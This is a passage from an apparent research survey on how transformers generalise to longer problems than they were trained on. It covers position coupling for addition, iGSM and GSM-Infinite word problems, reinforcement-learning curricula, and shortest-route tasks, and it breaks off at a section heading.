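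Later work has not found a single best encoding. When Altabaa and colleagues compared nine, the best one varied by task, and none let a model add binary numbers eight times as long as those in training, at least with the highest bit first. Rotary encoding, the usual choice in large language models, seems particularly unsuited to addition. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes it as behaving in practice like a look-up a fixed distance back, but adding numbers requires a distance that depends on the length of the sum.

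### What happens when only the distance is new

Longer problems contain both new positions and new distances between tokens. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated the two by keeping every sequence at 256 tokens. Their models had to copy ten tokens after a delay, which was between 15 and 25 tokens in training and could be shorter or much longer in the test.

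Models with no position encoding handled new delays best and rotary models handled them worst, even though every position had appeared in training. An explicit encoding can therefore make it harder to handle new distances. But smaller models with no encoding had trouble learning the task even at the training delays, where models with explicit encodings were much more stable. Nevermann and Gros report the best of five runs for each encoding, though they found only minor differences between runs.

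The experiment supports leaving out the position encoding when a large enough model has to copy across unfamiliar distances. It did not test addition, where leaving out the encoding has not solved the problem of aligning digits.

### Labels that mark matching digits

One solution is to label the digits with "index hints", so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. To write the digit after "b", the model looks for the other two digits labelled "b", so it can match text instead of measuring distance. During training, the labels start at a random point in a fixed list of 102 symbols, so even short sums give the model practice with labels from the whole list.

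Zhou and colleagues combined these labels with reversed digits and a position encoding called FIRE. FIRE divides the distance between two tokens by the later token's position, both on a logarithmic scale, so the result stays between 0 and 1 at any length. They also drew position numbers at random from a wide range during training, so that the models would see high positions before being tested on longer numbers. The best of ten models trained on up to 40 digits added 100-digit numbers, 2.5 times the training length, with over 98% accuracy. Without the labels, the models did not generalise with any of the encodings tested.

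Labels in the text double the length of the input, and the model has to write them in its answer as well. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, avoided both problems by putting the same information into the position numbers. Here is their example, 653 + 49 = 702, with zeros added in front and the answer reversed:

```
Token      $  6  5  3  +  0  4  9  =  2  0  7  0  $
Position   0  6  7  8  9  6  7  8  9  8  7  6  5  0
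```

The ones digits (3, 9 and 2) all have position 8, the tens digits position 7 and the hundreds digits position 6. The dollar signs mark the start and end. The starting position of 6 is arbitrary. In training, the numbering starts at a random point so that the model learns a vector for every position it will need in longer sums.

Suppose the model has written 2 and 0 and now needs the hundreds digit. The two digits at position 6 add up to 6. To check for a carry, the model can look at position 7, where 5 and 4 make 9 but the answer digit is 0. That column must have come to 10, so there is a carry and the hundreds digit is 7. The look-up is the same for a sum of any length. When Cho and colleagues examined a trained model with one layer and two attention heads, one head attended to the digits needed for the column sum and the other to those needed for the carry.

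They also proved that a model of this size can add numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d, the number of entries in each token's vector, is at least 21. For d = 37, that is 1,022 digits.

The table compares the longest sums that each method could solve after different amounts of training.

| Longest numbers in training | Zhou and colleagues, best run | Position coupling, median run |
|---|---|---|
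| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
| 30 digits | 45 | at least 200 |
| 40 digits | 100 | at least 200 |

Position coupling had an extrapolation factor of about 7 at an accuracy threshold of 95%. With 30 or 40 digits in training, the true factor may be higher than the table shows, because the experiment had no position numbers for sums beyond 200 digits. However, Cho and colleagues chose which saved copy of each model to test by its loss on 200-digit sums, so long sums influenced the choice of model but not its training.

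McLeish and colleagues independently developed a nearly identical method called Abacus. According to *Position as Probability* (2025), Abacus reached 97.9% accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on 20 digits.

Giving matching digits the same position number was essential. Cho and colleagues also trained models with ordinary absolute positions and a random starting point, which trained every position vector but gave matching digits different numbers. These models generalised poorly. Ordinary rotary encoding failed as soon as sums exceeded the 40 digits used in training, but rotary encoding based on the coupled positions worked much better, up to 100 digits.

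### Adding more numbers than in training

Position coupling alone does not prepare a model to add more numbers than it saw in training. A model that answers directly has to combine eleven digits to write one digit of the sum of eleven numbers, and thirty digits if there are thirty numbers. In the paper that includes their parity experiment, Cho and colleagues solved this with a chain of thought that records the running total after each number, so each step adds only two numbers, however long the list.

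The model now has to know which two numbers to add as well as which digits belong together, so each token gets two position numbers. For 57 + 48 + 96 = 201, the full text looks like this, with the running totals reversed:

```
Token    0 5 7 + 0 4 8 + 0 9 6 = 0 0 0 > 7 5 0 > 5 0 1 > 1 0 2
Column   4 3 2 1 4 3 2 1 4 3 2 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4
Number   1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 3 3 3 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 3 3 3 3 4 4 4 4
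```

The running totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201. The "column" row matches digits of the same place value, as before. The "number" row pairs each number in the question with the running total it is added to. For example, 96 and the total 105 (written 501) are both labelled 3, and their sum, 201, is the total labelled 4.

Cho and colleagues trained models on sums of 2 to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, then tested them on up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. Their best design had only two layers with two attention heads each. Its median accuracy over six runs was at least 90% for every combination of sizes.

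| What grew | Largest in training | Largest solved at 90% | Extrapolation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many numbers | 10 | 30 | at least 3 |
| Digits per number | 10 | 30 | at least 3 |

Both factors hold when the number of digits and the number of addends increase together, and both are minimums because the test stopped at 30. The model's written output grows by a larger factor, from 132 tokens for ten 10-digit numbers to 1,023 for thirty 30-digit numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every running total was also right. If errors are independent, 90% accuracy over 1,023 tokens means about one error in 10,000 tokens.

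Neither running totals nor position coupling was enough alone. Models that used position coupling but answered directly scored close to zero outside the training range. Models that wrote running totals but used FIRE or no position encoding barely managed 13 numbers of 12 digits and failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits. Cho and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models trained with a chain of thought on up to 15 numbers generalised to only 18.

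Models trained on up to 13 numbers of 13 digits generalised further than those trained on up to 7 numbers of 7 digits. Increasing the training set from 20,000 to 10 million examples from the same range made no significant difference. Larger models were not reliably better either. A model with six layers and eight heads per layer scored as low as 67.8% on some combinations of sizes.

The same approach, with three position numbers per token, partly worked for multiplication. Models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits could multiply 20-digit by 15-digit numbers with a median accuracy of about 79%.

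### Reversed digits and padding

Writing the answer backwards helps because carries move from right to left. In 44445 + 55555 = 100000, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that starts in the ones column. A model that writes the leftmost digit first has to work out the whole chain of carries before it can write anything. If it starts with the ones digit, each new digit depends only on its own column and the carry from the previous one.

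In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, reversing the digits improved length generalisation with every encoding they tried. During training, accuracy rose suddenly with reversed digits and gradually with the normal order.

Padding shorter numbers with leading zeros makes all the numbers the same length and fixes the length of the answer. In the two-number experiments with position coupling, one-layer models needed both padding and reversed answers to generalise almost perfectly, while six-layer models did slightly better without padding or reversal. Cho and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn the harder procedure, but may use their extra capacity to learn a shortcut when the format is simple. When adding many numbers, models without padding performed well on longer lists, but their accuracy fell once the numbers had about 25 digits.

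### Large differences between identical runs

Even with labels, reversed digits and FIRE, success on longer sums depended partly on luck. Zhou and colleagues trained ten models on the same examples in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten reached a training loss close to zero and were perfect on sums of up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. It also rose and fell during a single training run.

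The order of the training examples also affected accuracy. The researchers combined three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the data, and accuracy often varied between orderings for the same starting weights. Some sets of starting weights led to high accuracy with almost any ordering.

This is why the earlier table favours Zhou and colleagues' method, as it compares their best run with the median run for position coupling.

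### Training on a longer related task

Models can also learn to handle longer sums from a different task. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained models on addition with up to 16 digits and on two simpler tasks with up to 32 digits: adding each column without carrying, and marking where the carries occur. The models used ordinary rotary encoding and reversed digits, with no labels or coupled positions.

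Models trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits. With the two extra tasks, the best runs could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, though results again varied between random seeds. Training on subtraction with up to 32 digits also helped, but training on copying the first of two long numbers did not. Seeing longer inputs was therefore not enough, and the extra task had to involve computation similar to addition. In successful models, addition and the extra task tended to rely on the same attention heads.

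The extrapolation factor is about 2 if only the addition examples count as training data. But the models were also trained on related tasks with 32-digit numbers, and accuracy stayed low beyond that length. The method therefore extends a skill only up to the length of the longest problems in the full training data. It worked best when the two training lengths differed by no more than a factor of two.

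Rotary encoding did better here than no encoding, the reverse of Kazemnejad's ranking. Nevermann and Gros also trained models on two copying tasks at once and found that the second task mostly made generalisation worse with rotary encoding. The best encoding therefore depends on both the task and what else is in the training data.

General training on text may have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned copies of SmolLM, a language model with 360 million parameters, saved at different points in its original training. The later copies generalised better to longer sums, although SmolLM could hardly do these sums before fine-tuning.

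### Training on the model's own answers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on its own answers to longer and longer addition problems. Huang and colleagues used the same method for tracking a state.

Filtering out wrong answers helps, and it doesn't require knowing the right ones. The sum of two 20-digit numbers must have 20 or 21 digits, for example, so an answer with 18 is wrong. An answer is also more likely to be right if several separately trained models agree on it.

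### Does position coupling give away the solution?

Position coupling supplies information that models had failed to learn on their own. Someone who already knows how addition works has to write a program that numbers the digits and, for longer lists of numbers, design the running totals and pair each one with the next number to add. The results therefore show that a model can apply a learned rule to much longer problems when it is told which digits to combine, but not that it can find those digits on its own.

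The model still has to learn to work out the carries and, for lists of numbers, to keep a long series of totals free of errors. People get similar help when they write a sum in columns, which lines up matching digits before they start adding.

The method also works outside arithmetic. Cho and colleagues gave models a grid containing mines, with row and column numbers as positions, and asked for the number of mines next to each empty cell. Models trained on grids between 5 and 9 cells wide were over 98% accurate on 12 by 12 grids and almost 90% accurate on 14 by 14 grids. Models with no position encoding failed even on the grid sizes they were trained on.

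In both addition and the grid task, the layout of the problem shows which items belong together, so a simple program can number them without solving the problem. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks with a known structure of this kind. In deduction from facts and rules, however, the rule needed next depends on what the rules say, so the program would have to find the proof before it could give each rule the same number as the step that uses it.

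## Arithmetic word problems with more quantities: pretraining and reinforcement learning

The sentences of a word problem can come in any order, so, unlike in a sum, the solver has to work out from their content which quantity to calculate next. Small models trained from scratch on word problems can solve new ones with up to about 1.5 times as many operations as the longest training problems. Reinforcement learning can raise this limit, but mainly when the training problems are just beyond what the model can already do. Some of its apparent success comes from training on the larger problems themselves.

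### How iGSM builds a word problem

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, introduced iGSM, a program that generates word problems in the style of GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths questions. The program first draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and arrows lead from each quantity to the ones that depend on it. It then writes one sentence for each quantity that the problem defines, shuffles the sentences and picks a quantity to ask about. A small problem of this kind might read:

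```
The park has 4 times as many owls as the zoo has lions.
The zoo has 2 more bears than lions.
The zoo has 5 lions.
Question: How many animals does the zoo have?
```

The graph has arrows from the lions to the bears, from the lions to the owls, and from both the lions and the bears to the zoo's total. No sentence defines the total, so the model has to know that lions and bears are animals. The sentence about owls is a distractor, and the worked solution leaves it out:

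```
Lions in the zoo:    a = 5
Bears in the zoo:    b = 2 + a = 7
Animals in the zoo:  c = a + b = 12
```

The size of a problem is the number of operations in this solution. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) counts a quantity calculated from t terms as max(1, t − 1) operations. Each of the three quantities here counts as one, so the problem has three operations. Size differs slightly from depth because some operations do not depend on one another, but more operations always mean a longer written solution.

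Many iGSM problems have a larger share of distractors. In a short example from *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), four of the five sentences are irrelevant to the question.

### More operations than in training

Ye and colleagues trained 12-layer models from scratch to write out solutions. They kept the arithmetic easy by using remainders after division by 23. They trained one model on problems with up to 15 operations and another on problems with up to 21. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

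| Most operations in training | Accuracy at that size | Accuracy on larger problems |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.3% | 92.0% at 20 operations, 88.9% at 21, 84.2% at 22, 77.9% at 23 |
| 21 | 99.5% | 96.0% at 28 operations, 94.1% at 29, 91.0% at 30, 88.5% at 31, 84.3% at 32 |

At a 90% threshold, the extrapolation factors are about 1.3 and 1.4. Memorised solution patterns cannot explain these results, because Ye and colleagues tested only on patterns they had kept out of training.

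The test problems required more operations and longer written solutions than any training problem, but their number of conditions stayed within the training range. In both training and testing, the sentences of each problem defined at most 20 quantities for the first model and 28 for the second. The experiment therefore shows that a model can carry out more steps than its training problems required, but not that it can search through more conditions.

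Both models used rotary encoding, which did poorly on longer sums. It may have been good enough here because every quantity has a name, so the model can find each quantity by matching text, much as it can find labelled digits in addition.

### Working out what is needed before writing

In the zoo example, once the model has written down the number of lions, it can calculate the number of either bears or owls. The trained models almost never made the wrong choice. On problems generated in the same way as the training data, their correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary quantities, even when the problems were larger than any in training.

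To find out when a model makes this choice, Ye and colleagues froze its weights and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal vectors. The probe predicted whether a quantity was needed for the answer, using only the model's state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. For the model trained on problems with up to 15 operations, the probe was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% of the time on problems with 23. Probes on an untrained network did much worse, so the information came mostly from the model's training.

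A probe can detect information that a model does not use, but the models' errors provide some evidence that they do use what the probe detects. When Ye and colleagues changed the question after generating a problem, the models sometimes calculated quantities they did not need. In more than half of these cases, the probe had wrongly classified the quantity as needed. Some mistakes can therefore be predicted before the model writes its first step.

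The model needs enough layers to do this planning. The probe recognised quantities close to the question from the early layers, but recognised those further away in the graph only from deeper layers. On problems with 32 operations, a 20-layer model scored 87%, while a four-layer model with about twice as many parameters scored 27%. Putting the question before the problem raised the four-layer model's score to 53%, perhaps because it could start planning as it read. A chain of thought avoids the limit of fixed depth only for reasoning that the model writes down. These solutions contain the calculations but not the planning, so depth still limits the planning.

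### Adding operations and adding distractors

*GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also written GSM-Infinite, builds on the iGSM method to test existing language models. The benchmark can increase the number of required operations and the number of distractors independently. The distractors depend on needed quantities, as the number of owls depends on the number of lions, so they are hard to recognise from the wording alone.

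Without distractors, accuracy stayed close to 100% on small problems, then fell steeply and levelled off near zero. If each step had the same chance of error, accuracy would fall fastest at the start, so this S-shaped curve suggests that individual steps became less reliable as problems grew. On the hardest of three problem types, accuracy first fell below 50% at 18 operations for GPT-4o, 50 for o1-mini and 100 for DeepSeek-R1. The last two are reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought.

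To compare models with a single number, Zhou and colleagues calculated the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of operations. The area is larger if a model stays accurate on problems with more operations. The table shows how this area changed when distractors extended the text to a given number of tokens.

| Model | No distractors | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
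| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,606 | 935 | 477 | 314 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,842 | 1,182 | 896 | 813 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2,187 | 927 | 682 | 564 |

DeepSeek-V3 was the best of the three without distractors and the worst at 16,000 tokens and above. By 32,000 tokens it had lost 91% of its area, compared with 71% for Gemini. A model that is good at long calculations is therefore not necessarily good at finding the relevant conditions. The researchers did not test reasoning models with distractors because of the cost.

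Distractors make problems harder through their similarity to the relevant text as well as their length. A retrieval program that selects relevant passages could filter out sentences such as "The sky is blue", but it could not separate GSM-Infinite's distractors from the needed conditions. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) similarly found that making distractors more similar to the question lowered accuracy and lengthened models' reasoning, whereas making them longer did not lengthen the reasoning.

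The models in the table date from 2024. *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports GSM-Infinite scores of 87 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 47 for DeepSeek-V3.1, but on a different scale from the areas above, and newer models have appeared since. The training data of all these models is unknown, so the results do not measure length generalisation.

### Three stages of training under control

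When a model's training data is unknown, it is also hard to tell whether reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve larger problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on problems from the GSM-Infinite generator. They separately tested transfer to problems with more operations and transfer to new settings, such as schools instead of zoos, with the same underlying calculations.

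For the first kind, the numbers of operations were as follows:

| Stage | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on worked solutions | 2–10 |
| Reinforcement learning, one range per model | 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 |
| Test | 2–10, 11–14 and 15–20 |

An appendix gives the easiest range for reinforcement learning as 8–10. The researchers measured both pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts does. An attempt succeeded only if every step and the answer were correct. A rise in pass@1 alone suggests that a model has become more reliable, while a rise in pass@128 means that it can solve problems it previously could not solve even with many attempts.

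After pretraining, the model solved nearly all problems with up to 10 operations within 128 attempts, some of those with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning then had different effects depending on its training problems:

- **7–10 operations.** The reward soon stopped rising. Pass@1 improved on problems within the pretraining range but pass@128 did not, so the model became more reliable without solving new problems.
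- **11–14 operations.** Pass@128 rose both at 11 to 14 operations and at 15 to 20, a range that neither stage of training had covered.
- **17–20 operations.** The reward again stopped rising, and the model learned little.

Reward rose steadily during training on problems with 9 to 12 operations. On problems beyond the pretraining range, pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved the model's predictions of correct solutions with 15 to 20 operations more than training on problems with 17 to 20 did.

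Difficulty matters so much because of how the model is trained. It writes six solutions to each problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all six fail, as they usually do on problems that are far too hard, or all six succeed, no solution is better than the rest, so there is none to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training on problems that the model usually fails on the first attempt but sometimes solves within several, and choosing new ones as it improves.

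Pretraining also has to leave room for reinforcement learning to improve the model. The researchers kept reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of harder problems in pretraining. A larger share led to better final results but a smaller gain from reinforcement learning. The largest gain, more than 22 points of pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, came when 20% of the pretraining problems had 8 to 10 operations.

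#### Dividing the budget with mid-training

Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model is trained on more worked solutions, here mostly with 11 to 14 operations. To compare mid-training and reinforcement learning fairly, Zhang and colleagues converted the compute used for reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens. Each reinforcement learning token takes 5/3 as much compute as a mid-training token, and each problem needs six solutions with a total length of 2,048 tokens each, so one problem is equivalent to 5/3 × 6 × 2,048 = 20,480 mid-training tokens.

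On problems with 11 to 14 operations, pass@1 was highest when 80% of the budget went to mid-training and 20% to reinforcement learning. On problems with 15 to 20, a split of 20% mid-training and 80% reinforcement learning did best, and combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. But with budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the largest problems, while the 20/80 split still had the highest pass@1.

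Rewarding only the final answer can reinforce faulty solutions that happen to reach it. Adding a reward for each correct step raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

#### New settings

In the experiments on problem settings, the pretraining data contained zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and, in some runs, a small share of school problems with only two. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of both kinds, with up to 20 operations. The model learned to solve school problems even at 20 operations if they made up 1% of pretraining, but not if they made up 0.1% or were absent. The test problems had no more operations than the training problems, so the result concerns new vocabulary more than length.

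Two further experiments come closer to length generalisation, because reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. When two-operation school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, performance on larger school problems improved little. It improved substantially when school problems made up only 0.1% of the data but had 2 to 20 operations. The ability to solve large problems in one setting therefore did not simply carry over to another in which the model had seen only small ones.

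### Chaining short problems on a rising schedule

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a released language model, Qwen2.5-3B Instruct. Their method, h1, makes long problems by feeding the answer to one GSM8K question into the next. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10. A wallet costs ten times that amount, and its buyer is $5 short. That 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that James writes to each of two friends twice a week, for a total of 1,040 pages a year. Longer chains have more conditions, greater depth and more tokens, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

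The model trained first on single questions, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 training steps at each length. It was rewarded only for a correct final answer, which the software calculates when it builds the chain. The table shows accuracy in percent by chain length. The three alternatives to this rising schedule used the same total amount of computation.

| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
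|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Single questions only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Lengths 1 to 5 mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rising schedule, up to 3 | 84.9 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 15.6 | 8.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
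| Rising schedule, up to 5 | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

The largest gains are on chains of two to five questions, all of which the final model had trained on. These gains show that the schedule extends the training range effectively, but they don't show that the model generalises beyond it. On chains of six to eight, accuracy stayed below 4%. The longest chain the model solved with at least 50% accuracy had two questions, so it had not mastered its training range. The distinction between gains within the training range and generalisation beyond it also matters for reinforcement learning on map routes and logic puzzles.

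The model generalised somewhat to longer chains during training. After it had trained on chains of up to three, its accuracy on chains of four and five was more than double the original model's, before it had trained on either. This generalisation makes the schedule work, because after each stage the model solves enough problems of the next length to learn from them. With 128 attempts per problem, the final model also solved considerably more chains of six to eight than the original model.

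Better accuracy on single questions did not account for the gains. If errors were independent, the original model's 82.8% accuracy on single questions would give 69% on chains of two and 57% on chains of three, but it scored only 35% and 20%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require additional skills, such as keeping track of earlier results. However, inserting an earlier answer into a question changes its numbers, which may make the question harder and explain part of the gap.

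### Why the schedule has to rise

The researchers' theory explains why training only on long chains fails. If each question in a chain of ten has a 50% chance of success, given that the earlier ones are right, the whole chain succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so almost no attempt earns a reward. If earlier training has raised the first nine questions to 95% each, the chain succeeds about 32% of the time, even with the last question at 50%.

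In the theory, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length when a model trains directly at the target length, but only linearly when training length increases gradually. The proof assumes that the skill for each position in the chain has its own parameters and that the model does not forget earlier skills. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) makes the same argument against training directly at the target length when a model is competent only on short blocks of reasoning.

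Even when reinforcement learning works, longer problems can take many more training steps to learn. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained language models on logical proofs and found that the number of steps needed for 90% accuracy grew as a power of proof depth. The exponent ranged from 1.05 for the simplest logic to 2.60 for the most expressive, so doubling the depth took about two to six times as many steps.

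## Shortest paths on maps: long routes from short ones

Route-finding is a natural test of whether a model can build long solutions from short ones, because every part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on routes of up to 20 steps. (This is a different Tong from the one behind the PITA dataset.) The model could find shortest routes on maps where it had never seen one, but it did much worse on longer routes, even on the map it had trained on.

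### Learning the maps before the routes

Each map is a grid of locations in which some links between neighbours are blocked. The training map has 2,000 locations, arranged 50 by 40. The three test maps range from 30 by 30 to 50 by 50 and share no locations with the training map.

The prompt names a start and a destination but does not describe the map, so the model must learn the links in pretraining. The researchers pretrained an eight-layer transformer with rotary encoding on 10 million random walks across all the maps, including the test maps. Afterwards it could reach any destination without making an impossible move, but its routes were about 14 times as long as necessary, and none was the shortest possible.

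Fine-tuning then taught it shortest routes, on the training map only. A training example looks roughly like this, with each letter standing for a move east, west, north or south:

```
from 417 to 902:  E E S E S S
```

The model writes the route one token per step, without writing any reasoning first. A longer route therefore means more depth and more output, while the question and the map stay the same size. Unfamiliar positions are unlikely to cause trouble here, because the random walks averaged about 130 tokens and the longest test routes had about 50 steps.

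### New maps were easy and longer routes were hard

An answer counted as correct if it was any of the shortest routes. For route lengths within the training range, the model scored above 90% on the unseen maps. Beyond 20 steps, its accuracy fell steeply, and by nearly the same pattern on the training map as on the unseen ones, so unfamiliar places were not the cause.

Scores were higher when Tong and colleagues accepted any valid route to the destination, but they still dropped substantially beyond the training range, so strict scoring was not the cause of the drop either. The kind of error also changed with route length. On routes of 10 to 20 steps, 80% of errors were detours that reached the destination. On routes of 40 to 50 steps, 45% of errors were detours, while in 49% the model never reached the destination and in 6% it tried an impossible move.

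A probe could read the remaining distance to the destination from the model's best layer with 86% accuracy, using ten classes that covered 1 to 20 steps. This worked on a map the probe had not trained on. The model may therefore be choosing whichever neighbour is closer to the destination, a rule that works on any map. Fine-tuning never required the model to judge distances above 20 steps, which could explain its trouble with longer routes, but the researchers did not probe those routes.

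### Routes whose halves the model could solve

A model could fail on a long route simply because the route has more parts, any of which might be hard. To check this, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two halves, both within the range of lengths used in training, and gave the model each half as a separate problem.

| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single half solved | 92.0% | 89.3% |
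| Both halves solved | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route solved | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Whole route solved, among routes with both halves solved | 81.1% | 58.9% |
| Whole route solved although a half failed, among all routes | 8.2% | 6.1% |

The figures fit together as follows:

P(whole) = P(whole | both halves) × P(both halves) + P(whole, but not both halves)

For the longer band, that is 0.589 × 0.796 + 0.061 = 0.530.

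The rate for both halves is almost exactly the square of the rate for one, so the halves fail roughly independently. If long routes failed only because errors compound, the model should have solved about 85% of the shorter band and 80% of the longer one, but it solved 77% and 53%.

Most of the 24-point drop between the bands comes from failures to join the halves, which the researchers call "recursive instability". If the halves had become harder but the success rate for joining them had stayed at 81.1%, accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points. It would have fallen by about 19 points if the halves had stayed equally hard and the joining rate had dropped to 58.9%.

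"Joining" is a loose description, though, because the model writes the whole route with the distant destination in its prompt, rather than solving two halves and connecting them. In the shorter band, it solved most of the routes for which it had failed one or both halves as separate problems, so the long problem is not just the two short ones in sequence. Splitting the routes into halves rules out harder parts as the main cause of the failures, but it does not show where along the route the model goes wrong.

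*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a possible explanation. According to its theory, a model trained on example paths stores which locations are linked and which can be reached from which, but only where the examples show this. It cannot learn that if b is reachable from a, and c from b, then c is reachable from a. Such a model could learn both halves of a route and still fail to choose the right first step towards the far end.

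Models can also fail to combine familiar parts when problems are no longer than those in training. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained transformers to turn one 6 by 6 board of digits into another by shifting rows and columns and rotating small blocks. Training solutions had one to nine actions and test solutions up to twelve. The largest model solved 80% of ordinary test problems, but only 55% of a set in which many actions partly cancelled or hid one another's effects. The gap was already present at lengths covered in training. When the researchers changed the problems of up to nine actions so that each action worked on a separate part of the board, the score rose to 78%. Map routes are simpler in this respect because a move never changes the map.

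### What different training data could do

Tong and colleagues also examined which training data helps most when the total amount is fixed. They first tested routes on new maps within the training range. Distinct questions, meaning different pairs of start and destination, helped more than extra answers to the same question. The model scored 94% after training on a small set of only distinct questions, and 82% when a set of the same size had fewer questions with 32 alternative shortest routes for each. Adding hundreds of thousands of distinct questions to the small set made almost no difference.

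The choice of training questions also mattered. The researchers separated coverage, the share of the map's locations that appear in training questions, from diversity, the number of destinations paired with each start. Raising diversity to its maximum lifted accuracy from 8% to 29% at 4% coverage, and from 47% to 91% at 32% coverage. Wide coverage could partly make up for low diversity, but not the other way round.

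A small experiment on mathematics problems had a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 worked solutions to problems about gains and losses. The model scored 70% on these problems before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it scored 82% when the training problems covered as many combinations of operations as possible, 74% when they covered fewer combinations with more problems for each, and 72% when each problem came with ten solutions.

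None of this helped with longer routes. At every budget, the model that did best on new maps still failed beyond the training range. But adding routes of 32 or 34 steps, amounting to about 1% of the training data, raised accuracy on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Routes of 22 or 24 steps gave only small gains, even when they made up 12% of the data, and routes of 80 steps made the model worse.

This remedy extends the training range to cover 30-step routes rather than getting the model to generalise to them. It takes very little data, though, so the model seems to already have most of what it needs for routes of that length. The practical difficulty is that someone has to know in advance roughly how long the routes will be.

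### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Checking a route is easy, which makes the task well suited to reinforcement learning. Tong and colleagues continued training partly fine-tuned models with a reward of 1 for a shortest route and 0 for anything else. On new maps, these models never did better than models trained with full supervised fine-tuning.

For longer routes, the researchers trained models for many passes over the same data. With supervised fine-tuning, the models improved at first and then overfitted, so accuracy on long routes fell sharply. With reinforcement learning, accuracy stayed steady for up to 20 passes but never beat that of the best supervised model, and the two methods led to similar kinds of error. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning helps most when a good answer is much harder to produce than to check, which isn't the case here because the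 shortest route is easy to compute. The choice of practice problems may also matter, since these came from within the existing training range, while in the word-problem experiments reinforcement learning brought gains when it used problems slightly beyond the training range.

The researchers also sampled ten routes per question at test time and kept either the most common or the shortest. Both methods raised accuracy somewhat, especially keeping the shortest, but accuracy still fell as routes got longer, much as before. The model trained by reinforcement learning only matched the supervised model's single attempt, even when the shortest of its ten routes was kept. Reinforcement learning may have narrowed the range of routes it produces.

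### Chains of 11 steps from training on 4

A study from January 2026 reached a much more favourable result with reinforcement learning. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, gave a model the links of two separate chains in no particular order, followed by a starting point on one of them:

```
Links:  c→d   p→q   a→b   r→s   b→c   q→r
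Start:  b
```

The model writes one location after another until it writes the end of either chain, here d or s. The reward depends only on whether that is the end of the chain it started on, so a model could go back and forth between locations and still earn it.

In the main test of longer problems, each chain had 12 locations. Every training example started at most 4 steps from the end, while test examples started up to 11 steps away, the most a chain of this length allows, giving an extrapolation factor of 2.75. The model had one layer, linear attention (without the softmax) and no positional encoding. It solved every test example, always by walking straight along the chain. As on the maps, only the depth and the length of the written route increased. Each example used a newly drawn chain, but every prompt listed 22 links.

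Training on the easier examples even worked slightly better than training on the full range. A model trained on starting points at every distance scored 99.3% and went straight to the end in 94.2% of cases.

### Why the short examples are necessary

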